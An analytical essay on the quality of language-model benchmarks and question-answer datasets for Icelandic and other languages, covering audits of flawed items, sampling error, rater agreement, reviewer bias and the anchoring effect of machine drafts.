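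Two public leaderboards rank language models on Icelandic. Miðeind, the language technology company behind WikiQA-IS, runs one, and a European project called EuroEval runs the other. Ingimundarson and colleagues examined twelve of the tests they use, leaving out two that some of the team had helped to create. They drew a random tenth of each test, up to 250 items. Three of the five authors, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, then gave every sampled item one of three labels:

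- Valid.
- Flawed, meaning that it contains errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary.
- Severely flawed, meaning that the answer is wrong, the item has some other serious defect, or it is plainly a poor machine translation.

For question-answer sets, the raters used the source article only to check the pair, so they did not count errors in the article itself. The table leaves out three grammar tests. Agreement between the raters runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1.

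| Test | Origin of the Icelandic items | Items sampled | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-IS (common sense) | People translated and adapted them | 109 of 1,088 | 0.54 | None severely flawed |
| NQiI (questions and answers) | People wrote them | 213 of 2,132 | 0.73 | Some mismatched pairs |
| Belebele (reading) | People translated them, according to its makers | 90 of 900 | 0.49 | Surprisingly few valid |
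| WikiQA-IS (questions and answers) | A model wrote them and a person reviewed them | 200 of 2,000 | 0.54 | Much better than MultiWikiQA-IS, with some errors |
| MultiWikiQA-IS (questions and answers) | A model wrote them | 250 of 5,004 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| School science, Miðeind's version | Machine translation | 112 of 1,119 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| School science, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 112 of 1,116 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
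| MMLU-IS (57 subjects) | Machine translation | 28 of 277 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
| HellaSwag-IS (common sense) | Machine translation | 250 of 9,368 | 0.22 | None valid |

The comparison that matters most here is between the two sets that a model wrote from Wikipedia. Fewer than half of the sampled items in MultiWikiQA-IS, the unreviewed Icelandic part of *MultiWikiQA*, were valid. WikiQA-IS, which the audit calls IcelandicQA, did much better, though it still had errors after a reviewer had approved every pair. (The paper shows the exact shares for these two sets in a chart and does not print the numbers.)

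### What else separates the two Wikipedia sets

Review may not explain the gap between these two sets, because they differ in many other ways. GPT-4-turbo wrote the pairs in WikiQA-IS, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote those in MultiWikiQA-IS. WikiQA-IS covers only Icelandic culture and history, while for MultiWikiQA-IS Smart took articles on any subject and required answers that appear word for word in the text. Icelandic nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a phrase copied from an article can have the wrong ending when it stands alone as an answer.

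WikiQA-IS had also been through a score filter and a spelling and grammar program before its reviewer saw it. The audit's labels don't separate factual errors from language errors, so part of WikiQA-IS's advantage may be due to that program.

The school science test suggests how large such differences can be. According to Ingimundarson and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both Icelandic versions from the same English questions, and the audit reports no human correction of either. Yet the raters found 55% of one version valid and only 20% of the other. Since two apparently unreviewed versions can differ this much, a large gap between WikiQA-IS and MultiWikiQA-IS could also arise without review.

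The raters also knew which sets were synthetic and were writing a paper about flawed tests, which they acknowledge may have biased their labels. The review of WikiQA-IS probably still improved the data, since the reviewer corrected most of the pairs that were kept. But the audit doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the review.

WikiQA-IS allows a better-controlled comparison, because the reviewed and unreviewed pairs that Arnardóttir and Einarsson released came from the same generator, prompt, score filter and spelling program. An auditor could draw 250 pairs from each part, shuffle them, hide where each came from, and ask raters to label factual and language errors separately. If 20% of the unreviewed sample and 5% of the reviewed sample were faulty, the difference would be 15 percentage points, give or take about 6. Ratings by native speakers cost between $0.57 and $1.71 per pair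 for CultureSynth, so the audit would probably be inexpensive.

Nobody seems to have published such an audit. It would need two precautions:

- News stories supplied 5% of the reviewed pairs but almost 10% of the unreviewed ones, and the reviewer rejected news pairs far more often. The auditor should therefore sample only pairs from Wikipedia.
- Arnardóttir and colleagues say that time allowed them to review only a portion of the pairs, but not how they chose it. If the reviewer happened to get the better drafts, the comparison would flatter the review.

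The result would also combine the effects of correcting some pairs and discarding others. Separating these effects would require the original drafts of the reviewed pairs.

### Turkey the bird

The low score for Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, surprised the Icelandic raters. Its makers state that they used no machine translation and relied only on experts fluent in English and the target language. But in one Icelandic item with places as answer options, "Turkey" is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. The mistranslated option is the correct answer, so a model that reads Icelandic well has good reason to reject it.

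Ingimundarson and colleagues infer from the text that the translators used machine translation at least some of the time, because no fluent speaker would make this mistake. Even if they are wrong about the cause, nobody who knew Icelandic can have read this item carefully before its release.

*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in FLORES+, a translation test covering more than 200 languages. Professional translators and reviewers had worked on it, and its makers claimed a quality score above 90%. The team had one native speaker of each of four languages check 50 sentences. Because the original papers do not explain how the score was calculated, they tried two formulas. One gives each sentence points according to its worst error, and the other deducts penalties in proportion to the number of words.

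| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Sentences unfit for use | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

One Jinghpaw sentence says police told people "to organize the houses that blocked the way", when they had asked protesters to move back onto the pavement. One person judged the sentences in each language, so the counts depend on that person's standards, and the 50 sentences were the first in the file, not a random sample. Most of the faulty South Azerbaijani sentences had spelling errors, many involving an invisible character that separates letters, and use of that character varies. Still, one correct sentence in 50 is hard to reconcile with the claimed quality.

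Text that people wrote from scratch needs checking too. NQiI, for example, pairs a passage about Kim Jong-un with a question about the capital of Bolivia. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a very hard test of 2,500 questions written by specialists, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes how experts repaired 1,143 of them. Two teams independently proposed corrections to each faulty question, and experts then settled on one version. Questions that remained doubtful went into a separate "uncertain" set.

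### Counts from before and after a check

Some projects have counted the faults people found in items that had already passed other checks. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 turn existing Korean test questions into new ones that required the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. The same model then checked each new question against eleven criteria. A question passed only if it met all eleven and a weaker model answered it wrongly.

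Native speakers read 301 of the questions that passed and sent back 49, or 16%. GPT-5.5 rewrote these using the reviewers' comments, and the reviewers accepted 35 of the new versions. The other 14 were still not good enough, so corrected question-answer pairs need another review before they go into a dataset.

The 16% comes from a strict rule under which a single "borderline" rating sent a question back. The automatic check may also have raised the figure by selecting questions that a weaker model "failed". If the reference answer is wrong, a weaker model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so this selection can favor questions with wrong reference answers.

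A second audit of finished data can find about as much. *RealCompanion* (2026) tests how well models understand people from long records of their conversations. A model that had taken no part in building the test checked all 1,533 items and flagged 443, and the team then manually reviewed its objections. They removed an unsupported part from 129 items, replaced the answers to 19, rebuilt 30 and withdrew 67, together 16% of the test. They left another 108 unchanged after checking them again.

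The Faroese project offers the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement for synthetic question-answer data. Simonsen and colleagues found that about 57% of the drafts failed the first check, but only about 2% of the approved pairs failed the second. Most of the improvement was in grammar.

The amount of correction needed depends heavily on the language. For *MGSM-Pro* (2026), native speakers who corrected templates for mathematics questions had to change 4.4% of them in Chinese, 7.6% in French and 9.2% in Japanese, but between 67% and 72% in Amharic, Twi, Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili. The edit rates for the translated Indian tests also varied widely. A team that works in Swahili therefore can't rely on a review that found few problems in French.

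### How far a sample can vouch for a dataset

Most projects can audit only a sample. Suppose a dataset about Kelvara has 10,000 pairs, and a historian checks 200 of them, picked at random, and finds 10 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another 200 pairs might have contained 6 errors or 15. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. Here the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the whole dataset could plausibly contain between 270 and 900 errors.

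The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of pairs checked and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A sample of 200 is about as informative for a million pairs as for 10,000. Halving the width of the interval requires checking roughly four times as many pairs. For example, 40 errors in 800 pairs would give an interval of 3.7% to 6.7%.

A sample without any errors does not show that the dataset has none. If 2% of all pairs were wrong, each random pair would have a 98% chance of being sound, and the chance of drawing 150 sound pairs in a row would be

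0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048

If 200 of 10,000 question-answer pairs were wrong, an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 150 would contain no wrong pairs about one time in 20. A clean sample of 150 therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of about 2%.

These calculations assume a random sample. An auditor may have good reason to check suspicious items more often, but then has to correct the estimated error rate for it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims from a model's answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and found 5 wrong. The sample overrepresented claims that a second model judge disputed. Of those, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gave an estimated error rate of 3.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%, or between 95 and 963 errors among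 the 14,274 accepted claims.

An average over the whole dataset can also obscure a high error rate on one subject. If 2% of the Kelvara pairs concern the ferrymen and half of those are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four pairs on the ferrymen, of which about two will be wrong. A team that cares about a minority's history should sample the pairs on that history separately.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and only for the faults that the raters looked for. In an audit of *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests whether misleading text can draw models away from the right answer, two people approved 149 of 150 items on every review question. They were told to assume that the source facts were correct, so the result is good evidence that the texts support their intended answers, but no evidence that those answers are true.

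### When the raters disagree

An error rate also depends on who does the rating. Suppose two people check the same 100 pairs and each reject 10. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82 pairs, because both accept most of them. Agreement measures such as kappa therefore correct for chance agreement. If 5 of the rejected pairs are the same, the raters agree on 90 of the 100 pairs, but kappa is only 0.44.

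The error rate depends on how we count the pairs the two raters disagreed on. Of the 100 pairs, each rater rejected 10, both rejected the same 5, and at least one rejected 15. The error rate could reasonably be given as 5%, 10% or 15%, and a larger sample would not show which to use.

For CultureSynth, Zhang and colleagues hired two native speakers for each of its seven languages from a professional service and trained them with guidelines and trial ratings. One Arabic rater judged 14% of the 120 sampled questions unclear, while the other judged all of them clear. The French and Portuguese raters differed by about as much. Both raters in each language saw the same questions, so sampling luck cannot explain these differences. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to different ideas of when a question makes sense on its own. A more precise written rule might have settled this.

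The paper reports an average of the two raters' results for each language, such as 92.9% clear in Arabic, but that figure matches neither rater's judgment. It also treats similar totals as a sign of consistency, which can be misleading. In Korean, each rater found about two-thirds of the questions culturally relevant, but the paper does not report how often they gave a question the same rating. If they had rated independently, they would have agreed on only about 56% of the questions.

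The paper also describes all 4,149 pairs in the public version of CultureSynth as manually verified, but reports ratings for only 840. The almost perfect ratings for answers are therefore better evidence about the generation method than about any particular pair outside the sample.

The Icelandic audit measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can handle three raters and counts a disagreement between "valid" and "severely flawed" as larger than one between neighboring labels. Alpha was 0.71 for MultiWikiQA-IS and 0.54 for WikiQA-IS. Ingimundarson and colleagues call these values "very good" and "good", using a scale developed for psychiatric diagnoses. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. By that standard, the raters agreed well enough to support a tentative error rate for MultiWikiQA-IS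 but not for WikiQA-IS.

Some conclusions hold despite low agreement between raters. HellaSwag-IS had the lowest alpha, at 0.22, but its raters disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, and none of them judged any of the 250 items valid. The lower alpha for WikiQA-IS may partly reflect its quality, because when most items are sound, a few disputed ones can lower alpha considerably. A rough comparison with MultiWikiQA-IS is still possible, but a precise error rate for the reviewed set would require raters to first agree on what counts as an error.

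## What reviewing finished pairs cannot fix

Even when reviewers agree on what counts as an error, they can judge only the pairs they are given. They can't make up for questions that were never written, and they may miss a mistake that also appears in the source passage. Most remedies require work before any pairs are generated, and some fix one problem but make another worse.

### Missing subjects and uneven deletion

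A reviewer can approve 200 pairs about Kelvara's festival without learning that the town expelled its ferrymen. Deletion can also reduce the share of a subject that the dataset already covers thinly, even if every deletion is correct. Suppose a dataset has 900 pairs about the well-documented festival and 100 about the poorly documented ferrymen. The generator makes more mistakes about the ferrymen, so the reviewer deletes 60% of those pairs and only 10% of the festival pairs. That leaves 810 pairs about the festival and 40 about the ferrymen, whose share falls from 10% to 4.7% (40 ÷ 850).

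Similarly, in Iceland, news stories supplied 11.5% of the pairs that the reviewer for Arnardóttir and colleagues read (274 of 2,390), but only 5% of those kept (100 of 2,000). Most of the rejected pairs probably had little to do with culture or history. But news was likely the better of the project's two sources for recent culture, and the team says its sources may miss subjects such as contemporary developments, oral traditions and specialist research.

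A team can detect this problem by counting the pairs on each subject before and after review, but it needs subject labels. The Icelandic dataset has no labels for literature, folklore or customs, but its team used a model to sort the 1,900 Wikipedia questions by type of answer. The answer was a person or a time for 65% of them. Only 6.6% fell outside the four main categories of people, times, objects and places, so questions about why something happened must be rare. A reviewer who corrects names and dates does not change these proportions.

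The best remedy is to repair faulty pairs on subjects that have few, and to write new pairs where repair isn't possible. In the illustration, somebody would have to write 50 new pairs to bring the ferrymen's share back to 10%. That target is arbitrary, because it only reproduces the balance of the original texts. People who know the town could instead list the subjects the data should cover before generation starts.

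A list of topics drawn up by curators will have gaps too. For MSQA, their test of local knowledge, Chen and colleagues gave question writers a list of subcategories. The history subcategories cover founding institutions and nation-defining events, long social movements, economic change, and political turning points that shaped national identity. A small town's expulsion of a minority could easily fall outside all of them.

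### Mistakes in the source

If the encyclopedia gives the year of Kelvara's flood as 1738 when it was actually 1783, a careful reviewer who checks pairs against it will approve 1738. The reviewer will also change 1783 to 1738 in any pair where the generator produced the correct year.

Checking an answer against a second source helps only if that source is independent of the first. Chen and colleagues told their reviewers to find one or two additional authoritative sources for each question they accepted, although another passage of the paper requires only sources that are available. Three websites that took a date from the same encyclopedia article amount to one source, so a reviewer has to find out where each got its information. The same applies to slanted accounts, since a ministry's website and a state textbook may both repeat the official version.

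Besides taking extra time, this remedy reduces coverage. Some true facts about a small place survive only in one parish register or one recorded interview. A strict two-source rule would remove these facts, including much of what the dataset has on poorly documented people. HistoricalMisinfo, a collection of 500 disputed events by Ortu and colleagues, has a related gap. It concentrates on the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, partly because reliable documentation is easier to find, so it has little on older distortions. For a dataset about local history, it may be better to keep a fact with a single source and label it as such.

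### Whose judgment the review applies

One person reviewed the Icelandic pairs, and one author edited the questions for KCaQA, the Korean dataset based on a school curriculum. Doing without recruited participants may have concentrated subjective influence on KCaQA, because one person's sense of what was too generic or too specialized affected every question, though Yoo and colleagues suggest that it minimized this influence.

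Adding reviewers helps only if they differ from one another in relevant ways. The study behind *JuICE* recruited native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned, mainly through universities and an online platform for paid research participants. The table describes them.

| | United States | South Korea | Indonesia | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
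| Women | 70% | 90% | 40% | 7% |
| Under 25 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 45 or older | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No one over 44 judged the Korean, Indonesian or Bangladeshi texts, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men. An account of a wedding that would seem wrong to most older Bangladeshi women could therefore have passed without comment. The researchers acknowledge that their data may overrepresent errors that younger and more educated people notice.

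The rule for combining reviewers' judgments also affects which errors are kept. *JuICE* kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. A second person confirmed 64% of the errors marked in American responses, the lowest rate, and 87% of those marked in Bengali responses, the highest. Most errors in the American responses were thick, while most in the Bengali responses were thin. The gap is consistent with a consensus rule removing more of the judgments that depend on personal experience, though other differences between the two groups could explain it.

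A hypothetical case shows the trade-off. Suppose 30% of Kelvara's residents, mostly descendants of the ferrymen, would object to an answer that calls the expulsion a "relocation". Suppose also that reviewers are residents chosen at random, that they work independently, and that each wrongly objects to 10% of sound pairs.

| Rule | Chance of catching the word | Sound pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
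| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and both must object | 9% | 1% |
| Two reviewers, and one objection is enough | 51% | 19% |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also lets the word through 91% of the time. The loss in *JuICE* was smaller because the second person saw the marked words and could recognize a problem they might have missed alone. Requiring agreement also suits the purpose of *JuICE*, because a test of model judges needs errors that are hard to dispute.

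A project curating pairs about a divided town has more reason to discuss a pair whenever even one reviewer objects. Reviewers will then spend time discussing many sound pairs, and they will need somewhere to record disagreements they can't settle. No voting rule can recover the views of people the project never recruited. *JuICE* at least lets readers see whose views its data reflects, by publishing an explanation for each error and advising users to look at the annotators' backgrounds.

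### Corrections that change sides

In a disputed case, a reviewer may replace one side's account with the other's and record the change as a correction. For example, a Korean reviewer might change "Takeshima" to "Dokdo".

For a question like "Who invented the radio?", one remedy is to accept several answers, and another is to say who holds each view. The two remedies suit different uses.

| Reference answer | Advantage | Cost |
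|---|---|---|
| "Guglielmo Marconi" | Short and easy to mark | Takes a side |
| Either "Guglielmo Marconi" or "Alexander Popov" | Still short, and does not penalize either tradition | A model that knows of only one claimant gets full marks |
| "Marconi is often credited, but Russians credit Popov" | Teaches a model that there is a dispute | Longer and harder to mark, and someone must decide which claims to include |

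Accepting several answers works best in a test with short replies. It is less useful for training, because if different examples each give a different name as the full answer, the model may learn to pick one. Attribution is better for training and for explanatory answers.

With either method, someone who knows the subject still has to decide which disputes are genuine. An answer that gives two accounts of the Kyshtym nuclear disaster should also say that one of them was a cover-up, but giving both sides without choosing between them might be the best available answer on who owns Dokdo.

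Many projects avoid the difficulty by leaving disputes out. The Icelandic guidelines require an unambiguous answer with no further information. MSQA requires a single objective answer that does not change over time. Branco and colleagues' guidelines for questions about Portuguese culture also require a single answer and rule out lists. They sensibly reject the question of who is right about legalizing abortion, but they would probably also exclude a question about what the two sides argued, because the answer would be a list.

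Even their example of a correct answer simplifies the history. They give 1869 as the year Portugal abolished slavery and reject 1761, when it banned only the slave trade. A reader would learn more from an answer with both dates. Single-answer rules make marking reliable, but applying them strictly will omit much of the history that people argue about.

### The influence of the machine's draft

People who review a draft tend to settle near the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid online workers. In the main part of the experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels applied to each. One label was for mistrust or skepticism about vaccines.

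Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked unaided, and three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that said they came from GPT-4, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The table compares the unaided group with the range across the other three, except for the last row, which covers only the plain-text group.

| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
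|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's accuracy (F1) against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Twice as many of GPT-4's labels won majority support when workers saw them as suggestions, even when the workers knew that the labels came from AI. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people said they based decisions on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19. Workers who saw the suggestions were also slower, perhaps because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, but there was no sign that the suggestions saved time.

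Five reviewers who have seen the same draft will agree more often than five who have not, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right. GPT-4 seemed much more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels it had influenced, so a test made of reviewed machine drafts could also overstate the accuracy of the model that wrote them.

Schroeder and colleagues chose a task without objectively right answers, so the results show that the suggestions influenced people but don't show that the labels got worse. The workers were not specialists, and the researchers think people with ties to the communities might resist the suggestions more. A reviewer with a passage at hand is probably harder to sway about a date than about tone or emphasis, where thick errors occur.

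In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States complete writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote it. The suggestions also saved the Americans more time than the Indians.

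Teams may use full drafts anyway because editing them can save time. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Good drafts cut their working time by more than half compared with writing from scratch, while poorer drafts saved only a little. But the editors could miss subtle inaccuracies or stay close to the draft's wording.

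In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers made smaller edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. They also found the AI-written abstracts more readable, so some may have needed less work. A newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), traced 11 of 15 major errors in short news videos to an AI tool whose errors the people making the videos had accepted and filmed. The counts do not show how many errors the same people would have made without the tool.

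The best remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the model's. In a project described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what a remark reveals about its speaker before they saw the model's labels. The model's labels still helped them find ones they had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for the speaker of the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

A small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) gives a rough estimate of the extra time needed to label text without seeing a model's labels. Two annotators first checked a model's emotion labels for 40 text fragments, then labelled text blind. Working blind took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the team went back to checking the model's labels. A test with two people is too small to show that anchoring was weak, and the time saved by checking labels conflicts with the larger experiment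 by Schroeder and colleagues.

Someone reviewing question-answer pairs could read the passage and the question, write an answer, and only then look at the stored one. This keeps the stored answer from influencing the reviewer, but a misleading question still can. A reviewer who independently answers "Which country does the legacy of Goguryeo belong to?" has already accepted the premise that it belongs to one country.

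### More pairs than people can read

All these remedies take time, and most projects can't review every pair even once. The Icelandic release contains 2,000 reviewed pairs and 10,644 unreviewed ones. (The paper's counts imply about 11,000 unreviewed pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The reviewer read 2,390 pairs to produce the 2,000, so reading the rest would take about four and a half times as much work as the first review.

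The paper does not report how long the review took. If each pair took five minutes, one person would need about 22 weeks to review the remaining Icelandic pairs and about four years to review the 98,677 pairs in the filtered dataset on Indian temples. Both reviews would take even longer if the reviewer wrote each answer before seeing the machine's.

A team can save effort by reviewing material before a program multiplies it. For KCaQA, one author edited 1,422 Korean questions, which grew into 34,128 question-answer pairs. But any mistake missed at this step also multiplies, and the review did not cover the answers, all of which models wrote afterward.

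Yoo and colleagues later inspected all the Korean material, which makes up half the dataset, and a random sample of the other half. They found the "Takeshima" answers in the half they only sampled. The paper gives no counts of such faults, so users can't tell how many remain in the answers that nobody read.

The simplest remedy is to release only the pairs that people have reviewed. This removes about five-sixths of the Icelandic project's pairs. It makes sense for a test, where a few hundred sound questions can be enough, but the loss is harder to accept for training data.

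### Questions written by native speakers

The main alternative to correcting machine-written pairs is to have people write them from local sources. Chen and colleagues built MSQA this way, in five stages:

1. The team collected native-language material, including encyclopedias, academic papers, government sites, dictionaries, news, forums and folklore websites.
2. Native speakers looked for culturally specific facts in this material, wrote a question and answer in the original language, and attached at least one source.
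3. Software searched for evidence, a model checked that each answer was unique and unambiguous, and three models attempted the questions to gauge their difficulty.
4. Inspectors checked the language, the cultural depth and the sources, and returned faulty questions with written comments.
5. Native speakers checked again that each question was appropriate and that its answer was right in the local context.

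This process addresses several limits of review because people choose the subjects, no one starts from a machine's draft, and inspectors look beyond the original source. Branco and colleagues gave writers more say over the subject. They paired their rules with examples of questions that pass and fail, and held a trial round to find out which rules the writers misunderstood.

But models had some influence on MSQA. If the checking model flagged an answer as ambiguous, the writer had to revise the pair until it passed. A model with little knowledge of a place may misjudge whether a local question has only one answer. Writers could also try their questions on commercial chatbots before submitting them.

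The inspectors' expertise was also limited. Chen and colleagues call them experts but say they recruited them for their language skills and education, not for specialist knowledge. Inspectors generally needed a university degree, and non-native speakers needed an advanced language certificate. During the writing stage, staff met once or twice a day to discuss difficult questions. These meetings probably made the questions more consistent but may also have discouraged unusual ones.

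MSQA has 1,064 questions, or about 97 per language. Its 261 history questions average 24 per language, so one question can move a model's history score in a given language by about four percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the set is too small for such detailed comparisons.

They do not report the hours or money spent. If each question took two hours of work in total, which is only a guess, MSQA would have taken more than 2,100 hours. At the same rate, one person would need about 34 years to write as many pairs as KCaQA contains. Branco and colleagues also describe a great deal of manual work behind their 327 questions. They keep the set off the open web so that developers don't train on it, which preserves its value as a test but means it can't improve any model directly.

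Native speakers who write questions bring the same biases of region, class and generation as those who review them. The nine students who had to judge what everyone in Portugal knows were between 19 and 25. Under their guidelines, questions should also have answers that would be different in other Portuguese-speaking countries. This helps reveal whether a model defaults to Brazilian answers, but it leaves out whatever Portugal shares with Brazil, Angola or Mozambique.

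MSQA draws only on publicly available material, so unpublished stories are missing from it too. The team also removed questions that someone might find disrespectful to a cultural or ethnic group. This rule helps keep out insults, but a cautious inspector might also use it to remove a question about why a town expelled a minority. Chen and colleagues recognize that MSQA can't test how a model handles disagreement about the past, because every question needs one objective answer. The Icelandic audit found that questions written by people need review too.

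Chen and colleagues plan to enlarge future versions by combining the two approaches. People would select trusted local sources, models would draft pairs from them with existing MSQA questions as examples, and native speakers would check the drafts that passed automatic filters. This would probably lower the cost per question while still letting local people choose the sources. But the models' drafts would again influence the people checking them, and the examples could steer the models toward subjects that MSQA already covers. To check for this, the team could have native speakers write some questions from the same sources without seeing any drafts, then compare their choice of subjects with the models'.
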